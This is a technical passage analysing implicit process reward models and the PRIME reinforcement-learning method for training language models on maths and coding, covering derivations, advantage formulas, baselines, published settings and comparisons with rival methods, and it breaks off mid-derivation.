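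| $q_t$ with $\beta = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.000002 |
| $q_t$ with $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.97 | 0.31 |

For scores this far apart, the usual $\beta$ gives a value close to the maximum, so a prefix from which the reference model almost never succeeds can still get a fairly high value. These limits assume the scores stay fixed while $\beta$ changes. Changing $\beta$ without retraining the PRM only multiplies every score by the same factor.

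Yuan and colleagues compare the lower bound to Math-Shepherd's soft estimate and the upper bound to its hard estimate, and suggest that a value between the bounds could avoid the errors of both estimates. But the bounds depend on the PRM's own scores for every continuation the reference model could write, whereas Math-Shepherd's estimates come from verified answers. The proposition therefore doesn't show that the implicit PRM is more accurate.

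The derivation also does not link the score to correctness. It uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so it holds for any two language models that share a vocabulary, including an untrained PRM. If the PRM and the reference model are the same model, every score is zero and the identity still holds. Any relation between the score and correctness comes from training the PRM on the outcome labels.

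$q_t$ also averages over the reference model's continuations, so if the policy has become good at algebra and the reference model has not, $q_t$ still depends on what the weaker model would write next. Cui and colleagues note that this makes the current policy a natural choice of reference, and they tested that option.

Another limit is that the initial predicted success rate doesn't depend on the problem's difficulty. It is 0.5 for every problem because the running sum is zero before the first token. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) traces a similar gap in DPO to a missing normalising term. In DPO's training, this term is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels. The cross-entropy loss is computed on one response at a time, so the term doesn't cancel and omitting it matters.

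It also limits how high the scores can go. Setting $t = 0$ in the proposition shows that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses is 1, so at most a fraction $e^{-c/\beta}$ of those responses can score $c$ or more. With $\beta = 0.05$, no more than about two in a billion can score 1.0 or more. The 500-token example therefore could not be a typical new response from the reference model, though it could come from a policy that has moved away from that model or from the PRM's own training set. If the reference model solves a problem 90% of the time, calibrated scores for its responses would be around 2.2, which the PRM cannot give them. The PRM can still rank the responses by scoring the wrong ones far below zero.

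### Evidence from choosing among responses

The first evidence for implicit PRMs came from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and a PRM picks one. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained PRMs on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions and was also the starting point for the PRMs. The researchers then used the PRMs to choose among 4, 16 or 64 responses to each of 500 MATH problems, written by three models of different strength. Each response's score was the lowest reward among its steps.

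| How the response was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single response, with no choice | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, with no reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same solutions | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, DPO loss | 50.4% |

The cross-entropy version beat Math-Shepherd by 0.6 points, or about three problems in 500, but lost to it when choosing among 16 or 64 responses from the strongest model. Their accuracy was similar, so the implicit PRM's main advantage was avoiding the 38.8-fold overhead of step labelling. An off-the-shelf model's probabilities, with no reward training, gave 6.7 of the 9.3 points that the cross-entropy version gained over a single response.

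Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Accuracy averaged 50.1% with the extra labels and 50.4% without them. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and the training method may not have been the best.

Training improved the cross-entropy PRM's scoring but made it worse at solving problems. It solved 28.6% of the problems itself, compared with 45.2% for the model it started from. This is one reason to keep the PRM and the policy as separate models.

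Later best-of-N comparisons are less favourable to the implicit PRM. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) retrained both kinds of PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Math-Shepherd's public solutions. The implicit PRM averaged 49.6%, Math-Shepherd 53.8% and a simple majority vote 50.2%. Most of the deficit came from responses written by Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three models used to generate them. With 64 Mistral-7B responses, the implicit PRM reached 17.6% and Math-Shepherd 33.2%.

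Best-of-N mostly tests how well a PRM ranks whole responses. ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution, is closer to what reinforcement learning needs. The same implicit PRM had an average F1 score of 32.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, on a scale of 0 to 100. Both scores are low, and a method that Jia and colleagues designed for this task reached 40.2 using only outcome labels.

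### The objection that it only spreads the outcome around

Wu and colleagues argue that the log ratio can serve as both an outcome reward and a process reward only under two assumptions (their Proposition 4). The outcome reward must be the response's total reward, and each token's reward must equal the change in value that the token causes. They consider these assumptions strong, especially the first. They write that if the label records only whether the final answer is correct, the method just distributes that label over the steps and ignores any other intermediate reward, such as the quality or conciseness of the reasoning.

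This is a fair description, but credit assignment means spreading an outcome over the steps that caused it. When only the final answer counts, the first assumption describes the task. The second is the definition of a process reward that Yuan and colleagues adopted. A developer who also wants short or readable reasoning needs a further reward, because an implicit PRM trained on correctness has no labels for those qualities.

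A harder problem is that the outcome label does not determine how to divide the reward among the steps. Two PRMs could score the three steps of a correct response as 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7, or as 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. Both sets of scores sum to 1.0, so the PRMs have the same loss on that response, although they disagree about which step was bad. Only data from other responses can determine which division is better. Gao, Chen and colleagues call such step rewards "weakly identified" and warn that the PRM may reward formatting patterns that happen to correlate with success.

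Jia and colleagues point out that adding up step rewards also suits reasoning poorly, because one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution. Nine sound steps with rewards of 0.2 each and a fatal step with a reward of −0.8 add up to 1.0, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.73 for a response that is certain to fail. The loss then pushes down the tokens of all ten steps with equal weight.

In Cui and colleagues' own test, a policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks after 240 training steps, compared with 36.9% for one trained on outcome rewards alone, which suggests that spreading the outcome helps. Two later teams found much less benefit. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on maths and coding with two small Qwen models, and Gao, Chen and colleagues compared them on maths with two Qwen and two Llama models. Across these eight comparisons, PRIME was ahead in four,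 by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and behind in four, by 0.3 to 4.4 points. Both teams were proposing rival methods and used PRIME as a baseline, and Wu and colleagues trained on only 7,000 problems per subject for two passes, which may have been too short to show PRIME's full benefit. Even so, PRIME does not reliably do better than training on outcome rewards alone.

The reply to the objection needs evidence that the rewards fall on the right tokens, but there is little. *From r to Q* (2024) gives an encouraging example from DPO. It altered a summary to state a more senior job and a higher salary than the original, and the token rewards changed at the false statements but stayed about the same elsewhere. This is a single hand-made case, and the model was trained on preferences between responses instead of right-or-wrong labels. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since the tokens with the largest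 implicit rewards early in DPO training overlapped only partly with those at the end.

Gao, Chen and colleagues tested individual tokens more directly. They cut solutions off at random points, took the five most probable next tokens at each point, and had the policy finish the solution once from each token, for 2,500 continuations in all. The correlation between a token's reward and whether the continuation succeeded was only 0.02. They expected a weak correlation, because a single token rarely decides a long solution, and one continuation per token is a noisy measure. Their PRM also differed from the standard kind in that its loss applies the outcome label to the running score at every token instead of only to the total.

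This change is a better test of whether the way of spreading the outcome across steps matters, because the labels stay the same. On ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds errors, it raised the F1 score of a PRM built on Qwen3-0.6B from 25.4 to 39.1, and that of one built on Qwen3-8B from 42.2 to 45.6. In reinforcement learning with the smaller model and no other change to the method, it raised the policy's average accuracy only slightly, from 14.7% to 15.4%.

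## The joint update, step by step

Each iteration of PRIME has seven steps, listed here in the order of the algorithm that Cui and colleagues print in their paper.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Start (once) | SFT model | Policy, PRM and reference model, all identical |
| 1. Sample | 256 problems, current policy | Four rollouts per problem |
| 2. Verify | Rollouts, known answers or test cases | One outcome label per rollout |
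| 3. Filter | The labels for each problem | The problems that the policy solves some of the time, with their rollouts |
| 4. Score | Remaining rollouts, PRM, reference model | One reward per token |
| 5. Update the PRM | Remaining rollouts and their labels | New PRM weights |
| 6. Compute advantages | Labels and token rewards | One advantage per token |
| 7. Update the policy | Remaining rollouts and advantages | New policy weights |

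### Three copies of one model

Before the loop starts, PRIME makes three copies of the SFT model to serve as the policy, the PRM and the reference model. For the main run, Cui and colleagues made the SFT model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 230,000 examples with responses written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The PRM could start from any language model that splits text into the same tokens as the policy, because the log ratio compares two probabilities for the same token. Starting from a copy of the SFT model avoids a separate reward-model training stage, and it performed better than the pre-trained EurusPRM in the test described earlier.

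Every token reward is zero at the first iteration, so the first policy update uses only the outcome labels and is exactly the one that RLOO would make without a PRM. The PRM still learns from this batch. It predicts a success rate of 0.5 for every rollout, so each correct rollout raises the PRM's log-probabilities for its tokens and each wrong one lowers them, with the same weight of 0.025. From the second iteration, the token rewards are small but no longer zero, and they grow as the PRM moves away from the reference model. The PRM therefore has little influence on the policy while it has learned very little.

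### Sampling and verifying

Each problem comes with a fixed format instruction, asking for a boxed final answer in maths or a marked block of Python in coding, so that the verifier can find what to check. The problems also need known answers or test cases. Cui and colleagues saved many of their datasets with known answers for reinforcement learning instead of using them in supervised fine-tuning. They report about 150,000 problems in the reinforcement learning data. The main run had 592 iterations of 256 problems, or 151,552 in total, so it used each problem about once.

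Verification comes before everything else because the filter, the PRM's loss and the advantages all use the labels.

### The accuracy filter

According to the README in the PRIME (2025) code release, the filter keeps only problems on which the policy's accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8. With four rollouts per problem, each labeled 0 or 1, it keeps problems with one, two or three correct rollouts.

Cui and colleagues give two reasons for this. One is that it concentrates training on problems of middling difficulty. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its four rollouts are mixed with probability $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$:

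| Policy's success rate on a problem | Chance that the problem passes the filter | Average share of correct rollouts when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 26% |
| 10% | 34% | 29% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 90% | 34% | 71% |

The other reason for filtering is that it balances the PRM's training data. Every problem that passes has at least one correct and one wrong rollout out of four, so correct rollouts make up between 25% and 75% of the labels. Without the filter, a problem with four wrong rollouts would lower the PRM's scores for the tokens in all four, including any opening they share, and no correct rollout would raise them. Wrong answers would probably outnumber correct ones, since the average outcome reward in the paper's plots stays between about 0.35 and 0.5. The PRM could then lower its loss by giving low scores to whatever the policy usually writes, which would teach it little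 about which steps matter.

The balance also affects the PRM's calibration. A problem that the policy solves 10% of the time reaches the PRM with an average of 29% correct rollouts (last column of the table). The PRM therefore learns success rates closer to one half than the true ones, and developers should expect this error when they check calibration on unfiltered rollouts, even if the PRM is up to date.

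To test the filter, Cui and colleagues ran RLOO on outcome rewards alone, with and without filtering, and report that the filter greatly reduced the variance of training. Their evidence is a pair of training-reward curves, with the filtered run much steadier, rather than a direct measurement of gradient noise. RLOO already gives zero advantage to every rollout of a problem whose four rollouts have the same label, so the filter probably helps by keeping those rollouts from taking up places in the batch. Without the filter, if 40% of a batch comes from such problems, only the other 60% contributes to the policy update, and that share varies from batch to batch.

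The filter also wastes some computation, since the policy has already generated the rollouts that PRIME discards. It also removes the problems on which process rewards would be the only signal. Four wrong attempts at a hard problem have the same outcome label, but a good PRM's scores could still show which attempt got furthest. Filtering out these problems loses that possible benefit, but it ensures that the policy learns from PRM scores only on problems where verified outcomes differ between attempts.

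### Scoring before the PRM update

The PRM and the reference model each process the remaining rollouts, and the log ratios of their token probabilities give the token rewards. Because PRIME filters first, neither model runs on discarded rollouts.

The PRM then takes its cross-entropy update on the same rollouts. The advantages use rewards computed before this update, so the policy at iteration 100 learns from a PRM that has trained on iterations 1 to 99. One passage in the paper puts the update before the rewards, but the paper's algorithm listing and the PRIME README both give the order described here, and an appendix confirms it as the default. Cui and colleagues also tried rescoring the rollouts after the update.

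In the default order, the PRM scores each rollout before training on its label, so the score is a real prediction. If the PRM trained on the label first, its process reward could partly reproduce the label, and the advantage would count the label twice. The PRM lags by one iteration, which is small compared with the hundreds of iterations a fixed PRM can fall behind.

The rewards have already been computed, so the PRM update doesn't affect the policy update that follows it. The two updates could run in either order within an iteration without changing the result.

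### The advantage formula

PRIME gives token $t$ of rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = \underbrace{\ell_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j}_{\text{outcome term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\gamma^{\,s-t}\,\bigl(r_{i,s}-b_i\bigr)}_{\text{process term}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the outcome label, $K$ is the number of rollouts per problem, $T_i$ is the rollout's length in tokens, $r_{i,s}$ is the reward of token $s$ and $b_i$ is a baseline for the token rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of rewards that come much later than token $t$, with no discounting at $\gamma = 1$.

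The outcome term is the ordinary leave-one-out advantage. In the process term, a mistake also lowers the credit of the tokens before it, and discounting shrinks the penalty for tokens further back. If the model drops a minus sign at token 300 and that token gets a reward of −0.135, token 200 receives the full penalty when $\gamma = 1$ but only about −0.049 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Cui and colleagues compute the two terms separately because mixing the raw rewards may cause numerical instability. Mixing would also leave late tokens in wrong answers almost unpenalised if a developer added the outcome label to the last token's reward and then centred the mixture token by token. In a wrong rollout of 500 tokens, where the other three labels average 0.667, each token would carry a five-hundredth of that baseline. The first token's return would be −0.667, but the last token's would be about −0.001.

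In an appendix, Cui and colleagues relate the process term to *potential-based reward shaping*, a 1999 technique that adds the change in some "potential" to the reward for each action. This can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The running sum of token rewards can serve as the potential. But the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the potential ends at the same value for every response, and here it ends at the PRM's score for the whole response. Two correct responses with PRM scores of 0.5 and 2.0 receive total rewards of 1.5 and 3.0, although the verifier rates them equally. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to PRIME, and a policy can still gain reward by raising its PRM score without solving more problems.

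### Which baseline PRIME subtracts

The paper is inconsistent about $b_i$. In the printed formula, Equation 5, it is the average *whole-response* score of the other rollouts, and the formula subtracts it from every single token. The text beside the equation refers instead to "averaged implicit process rewards". The paper's GRPO version is explicit, because it divides each response's score by its number of tokens before averaging. The matching baseline for RLOO is

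$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{r(y_j)}{T_j}$$

where $r(y_j)$ is the score of rollout $j$.

Taken literally, the printed version cannot work on responses of normal length. If the other three rollouts have an average score of 1.0, it subtracts 1.0 from each token. In a 500-token rollout that also scores 1.0, the first token's process term would be 1 − 500 = −499, while the outcome term is at most 1. If the other rollouts are also 500 tokens long, using the per-token average instead would subtract 0.002 from each token, and the process term would be 0.

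According to the PRIME README, which uses the same words as the paper, the released code computes the baseline from averaged process rewards, subtracts it from the reward at each step, and then sums the results. The README is weaker evidence than the training code, and "averaged" could mean averaged over rollouts only. But together with the GRPO formula and the arithmetic above, it clearly supports the per-token average, which the rest of this section uses. Anyone who implements PRIME from the paper should therefore divide by length.

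### Four tokens worked through

In the earlier example of four rollouts, two of them correct, each correct rollout has an outcome term of 0.667. To keep the sums short, suppose one of these correct rollouts has only four tokens, the per-token baseline is 0.005 and there is no discounting.

| Token | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Sum from here to the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.697 |
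| 2 | −0.03 | −0.035 | 0.015 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.672 |

The process term is never more than 0.050, or about 7% of the outcome term. Every token becomes more likely, including token 2, which the PRM gave a negative reward. Token 2 even has a larger advantage than token 4, which had a positive reward, because token 2 also gets credit for the good token after it.

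If the same rollout had been wrong, with an outcome term of −0.667, the advantages would have been −0.637, −0.652, −0.617 and −0.662. The update would make all four tokens less likely, with a slightly weaker push on token 3. At this scale, the outcome label determines the direction of the update, and the PRM only adjusts its size.

### How length changes the balance

Real responses are much longer than four tokens, and the process term is a sum over tokens while the outcome term is not. Suppose that each token in a rollout earns 0.0015 more than the baseline:

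| Length of rollout | Process term at the first token | Halfway | At the last token | Outcome term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.667 |
| 100 tokens | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.0015 | 0.667 |
| 500 tokens | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.0015 | 0.667 |
| 1,390 tokens | 2.09 | 1.04 | 0.0015 | 0.667 |

The last length is the average in the SFT training data. In rollouts longer than about 445 tokens, the process term at the start is larger than the outcome term and could turn a negative advantage into a positive one. Near the end of any rollout, the outcome term is still larger. The formula has no coefficient to set the balance between the terms, so the balance depends on $\beta$, the rollout length and how far the PRM has moved from the reference model.

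The table probably exaggerates the effect for long rollouts. The cross-entropy loss trains the total score, and its gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. At a score of 3, the loss weights the token gradients of a correct rollout about a tenth as heavily as at a score of 0. Long rollouts should therefore end up with smaller rewards per token and total scores in the low single digits, which still outweigh an outcome term of 0.667.

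The per-token baseline also favours short rollouts when scores are positive and long ones when they are negative. If one rollout has 1,000 tokens, the other three have 500 each, and all four score 1.0, the baseline is 0.002 and the long rollout's process term starts at 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. If all four scored −1.0, it would start at +1.0. Cheng and colleagues found that a related baseline, computed per step, led a policy to write its whole answer as one step. PRIME's policy cannot merge tokens in that way, but it can write fewer or more of them.

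This also weakens an argument in the paper's appendix. As the previous section explained, the PRM's scores cannot rise as high as the labels require. Cui and colleagues treat the shortfall as a constant that depends only on the problem, and they argue that it is harmless because it cancels when PRIME compares rollouts for the same problem. It does cancel when whole-response scores are compared, but with a per-token baseline it cancels at the start of a rollout only if the rollouts are equally long.

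### The clipped policy update

PRIME updates the policy with the clipped objective from PPO, which training maximises:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

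The ratio is needed because the policy takes more than one gradient step per batch of rollouts. In a run of 800 iterations, Cui and colleagues took 3,200 gradient steps, or four per iteration. At the first step, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the plain policy gradient. By the second, the policy has changed from the one that generated the rollouts. According to Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, a widely used open-source training library, taking several gradient steps on one batch makes the data effectively off-policy, meaning that they come from a different policy than the one being trained. Multiplying by the ratio corrects for this, but the correction is reliable only while the two policies stay close, and clipping removes the incentive for them to move further apart.

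Token 1 in the example has an advantage of 0.697. If two gradient steps raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped ratio is 1.2. Multiplying each ratio by the advantage gives 0.906 unclipped and 0.836 clipped. The objective takes the smaller value, which doesn't depend on the weights, so this token stops contributing to the gradient.

The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.652, but its ratio has risen to 1.3 because of changes to other tokens. The unclipped product is −0.848 and the clipped one is −0.782. The minimum is the unclipped product, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the token's probability back down.

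After the last gradient step, the updated policy becomes the "old" policy, and the next iteration samples from it. Clipping therefore limits how far the policy moves in one iteration but not over the whole run.

### Published settings

These are the default settings for the main run, which Cui and colleagues carried out on eight A800 GPUs with veRL, an open-source reinforcement learning library. The filter range comes from the README.

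| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting point of policy and PRM | SFT model |
| Reference model | SFT model, frozen |
| Problems per iteration | 256 |
| Rollouts per problem ($K$) | 4 |
| Accuracy filter | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Reward scale ($\beta$) | 0.05 |
| PRM loss | Cross-entropy on outcome labels |
| Baseline | Leave-one-out |
| Policy learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |
| PRM learning rate | 10⁻⁶ |
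| Batch size, policy and PRM | 256 |
| KL coefficient | 0 |

The PRM's learning rate is twice the policy's. The KL coefficient, which sets the penalty on the policy for moving away from the SFT model, is zero. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the difference between two models' probabilities. Clipping limits each iteration's change relative to the latest policy, so nothing in these settings keeps the policy near its starting point. Over 592 iterations, the policy's text can become very different from what the SFT model would write, so the PRM's rewards stay relevant only if its updates keep up with the policy's changes.

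## Choosing the settings of the joint update

Cui and colleagues tested some alternatives to the published settings, and later teams tried others. Much of this evidence comes from single runs, so small differences deserve little weight. For scale, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran each of their main methods with three random seeds in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, and reported spreads of 0.6 to 8.8 points around a method's average success rate.

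### The PRM's starting point

The PRM can start as a copy of the policy's own checkpoint, or developers can train it beforehand on labelled responses. The copy did better in the three-run test described earlier, even when the pre-trained EurusPRM also received updates. A pre-trained PRM does have an early advantage, because it can tell right answers from wrong ones at the first iteration, when a copy still gives every token a reward of zero. Starting from a copy also takes less data and computation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Cui and colleagues use for comparison, relied on a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 618,000 examples.

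Cui and colleagues did not test their conjecture that a copy of the SFT model suffers less distribution shift. EurusPRM also started from the SFT model, so the two PRMs differed only in EurusPRM's extra training, which may have hurt for a reason other than distribution shift. A PRM that has moved away from the reference model gives sizeable token rewards from the start, so EurusPRM's rewards could have outweighed the verifier's early on, even if EurusPRM ranked responses well.

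Pre-training the PRM on the SFT model's own rollouts would help distinguish between these explanations. Gao, Chen and colleagues pre-train their reward models this way, using one correct and one wrong response per problem, but they don't compare the result with an untrained copy.

The PRM doesn't have to start as an exact copy of the policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language policy on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle presented as images, with a PRM that started from a text-only model of the same family. The policy solved 91.7% of the puzzles on average, compared with 86.3% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone.

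### The reference model

PRIME's default reference is the frozen SFT model. The alternative is the policy as it was when it generated the current rollouts. The two give the same rewards at first and then diverge. Suppose the SFT model gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the PRM gives it 0.90, with $\beta = 0.05$:

| Policy's probability for the token | Reward with the SFT reference | Reward with the policy reference |
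|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| 0.85 | +0.020 | +0.003 |
| 0.95 | +0.020 | −0.003 |

With the SFT reference, the token's reward stays the same however likely the policy has become to choose it. With the policy reference, the reward shrinks as the policy's probability for the token approaches the PRM's, and turns negative if it exceeds the PRM's. The policy reference also suits the soft Q value better, for the reason given earlier.

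One drawback is that the PRM's scores shift whenever the policy does. If an update makes each token of a 500-token response 2% more likely on average, the response's score falls by about 0.5 even though the PRM hasn't changed.

The ceiling on scores also becomes stricter, because $e^{r/\beta}$ now averages 1 over the rollouts themselves. If half the policy's responses to a problem are correct, the average score of the correct ones cannot exceed $0.05 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.035$, a predicted success rate of 51%, so the scores will never be calibrated. With a frozen SFT reference, the ceiling loosens as the policy moves away from the SFT model.

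Using the policy as the reference takes less memory and computing time than using a frozen SFT model. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight and needs a forward pass over every rollout. The policy's old probabilities need no extra computation, because the clipped update already uses them. However, a KL penalty towards the SFT model requires that model's probabilities for the new rollouts, so a developer who wants the penalty has to keep the SFT model anyway. PRIME sets the penalty coefficient to zero, while *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001.

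Cui and colleagues ran both versions for about 350 iterations and found similar training rewards, but they did not publish test accuracies for this comparison. Gao, Chen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the policy reference, which raised average accuracy from 15.2% to 16.7% on Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% on Llama 3.2-1B. Their method also updates likely tokens that the policy did not sample, so it depends more on the reference than PRIME does.

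They attribute the gain to lower variance. Estimating a value under the SFT model from the policy's rollouts requires weighting each token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and these weights vary widely as the models diverge. But their PRM computes its values directly from the log ratio, and its loss gradient is not multiplied by these weights. The fading reward in the table above seems a more likely cause, since an SFT reference keeps raising the probability of tokens that are already more likely under the policy than under the PRM.

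The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the broader objection that any reference model adds uncertainty and can direct credit to unimportant tokens. Switching to a different reference model doesn't resolve this objection.

A third option, introduced as SPRO in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to keep the SFT reference and replace the PRM in the log ratio with the policy. This saves more memory, because a PRM in training also needs gradients and optimiser state. However, the reward then reflects whatever the policy has already learned, including its mistakes. In tests by Gao, Chen and colleagues, SPRO scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than PRIME on three of four models and 0.6 points lower on the fourth.

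### Training on pairs, and rewarding whole steps

iStar, a method by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses the previous policy as the reference and makes several other changes. They designed it for agents, which take a series of actions in an environment. In WebShop, one of their tests, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches an instruction.

For each task, the policy makes eight attempts, and a verifier or a judging model labels each one positive or negative. The PRM trains on positive–negative pairs with the DPO loss. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the ceiling on scores does less harm than it does with cross-entropy. However, a task yields no pairs if all eight attempts get the same label.

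The reward covers a whole step, which consists of the agent's reasoning and the action that follows it. iStar normalises these step rewards across the eight attempts, normalises the outcome rewards separately, and adds the two using a coefficient $\alpha$ of 1. PRIME has no such coefficient. iStar also doesn't sum the rewards of later steps, so a step's process credit depends only on its own reward.

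On WebShop, iStar succeeded 86.5% of the time, PRIME 81.5% and RLOO with outcome rewards 77.4%, averaged over three seeds. Single-seed runs show which parts mattered:

| Variant | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome rewards only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step rewards merged with the outcome reward before normalising | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Token rewards instead of step rewards | 82.0% | 89.1% |
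| Full iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The token-reward variant scored about the same as PRIME on WebShop, which suggests that most of iStar's lead over PRIME came from rewarding whole steps. The results provide little evidence for using pairs or the policy reference.

PRIME's cross-entropy loss works with the fractional labels PRIME uses for code as well as with binary outcomes, although Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that it works only with binary outcomes and give this as a reason for using pairs. Pairs do help when a judge can only say which attempt is better. iStar was tested on SOTOPIA, a set of open-ended social scenarios that a language model grades from 0 to 10. It raised the score on hard scenarios from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper calls these gains 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and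 7%.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for coarser rewards in conversations when they summed PRIME's token rewards over each turn. The ranking of turns within a conversation settled early in training, while the ranking of tokens took much longer. Three human experts also chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the turn rewards matched 47 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected by chance. This is better evidence of correct credit assignment than any available for single tokens. A long mathematical solution has no turns, though, so a developer would have to choose the step boundaries.

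### One scoring pass or two

By default, PRIME scores the rollouts before it updates the PRM. Cui and colleagues call the alternative, rescoring them after the update, *double forward*. It requires a second PRM pass in each iteration.

Rescoring the rollouts after the PRM update raised the PRM's accuracy on them, but the training rewards stayed close to those from a single pass. Part of the accuracy gain comes from the PRM having already trained on those rollouts' labels, so scoring once, before the update, is the better default. In iStar's algorithm listing, scoring also comes before the update.

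### The policy algorithm

Cui and colleagues combined the implicit PRM with four policy algorithms. These are the average accuracies they report on seven maths and coding benchmarks after 240 training steps:

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With process rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% | +4.1 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% | +1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% | +1.7 |
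| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% | +3.6 |

Process rewards helped every time, and RLOO performed best. But the table's 36.9% average for RLOO with outcome rewards looks wrong, because the seven scores that Cui and colleagues print for it average 38.1%. The other averages agree with their scores to within rounding. If the scores are right, RLOO gained 2.9 points from process rewards and PPO gained the most. The benchmarks are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so solving one more adds about half a point to the average.

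GRPO's small gain may come from its formula. PRIME's version subtracts the group's average reward per token from each token's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the rollouts' per-token averages, and then sums over the rest of the response. Suppose four 500-token rollouts have average token rewards of 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003. Without discounting, the process term at the first token of the best rollout is about 707, while the outcome term is around 1. RLOO's process term for the same token is 0.667. The GRPO formula as written therefore leaves the verifier with almost no influence. A developer who prefers GRPO should normalise after summing, or scale down the process term with a coefficient.

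PPO adds a critic, which Cui and colleagues consider redundant. Their results give this mixed support, since PPO with process rewards scored 1.6 points below RLOO but 1.6 above REINFORCE and GRPO. A stronger argument against the critic is that it has to predict rewards from a PRM that changes at every iteration. RLOO computes its baseline from rollouts that the same PRM has just scored, so a change in the PRM's scale affects both the reward and the baseline subtracted from it.

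Wang, Chen and colleagues saw this scale change directly. On a fixed set of conversations, the slope relating the PRM's scores to the true outcomes fluctuated throughout training. They also compared outcome rewards with PRIME's token rewards under three algorithms, using a 3-billion-parameter policy and simulated users. Each cell gives the result for outcome rewards, then for PRIME:

| Algorithm | Maths tutoring (accuracy) | Document writing (BLEU, overlap with a target text) | Medical advice (judge's score) |
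|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.8 → 22.6 | 40.6 → 41.9 | 58.4 → 52.1 |
| RLOO | 29.1 → 29.8 | 37.4 → 41.0 | 65.1 → 61.4 |
| GRPO | 26.4 → 30.2 | 39.3 → 39.5 | 66.4 → 56.4 |

PRIME helped in five of nine cases and hurt in all three medical ones. PPO did worst on tutoring, the task closest to Cui and colleagues' own. These results don't support the claim that process rewards improve almost any algorithm, although PRIME was a baseline for a rival method here, and conversations differ from single solutions.

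### Reward or value

PRIME uses the token rewards to reward the policy, but their running sum could instead act as a critic, whose prediction the algorithm subtracts as a baseline. The two formulas differ little algebraically, but when Cui and colleagues compared the two uses under REINFORCE, they concluded that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models.

Let $v_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ token rewards, so that $v_0 = 0$ and $v_T = r(y)$, the score of the whole response. Without discounting, the rewards from token $t$ to the end add up to $v_T - v_{t-1}$. The advantages are therefore

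$$A_t^{\text{reward}} = \ell + r(y) - v_{t-1}, \qquad A_t^{\text{value}} = \ell - v_{t-1}$$

and

$$A_t^{\text{reward}} - A_t^{\text{value}} = r(y)$$

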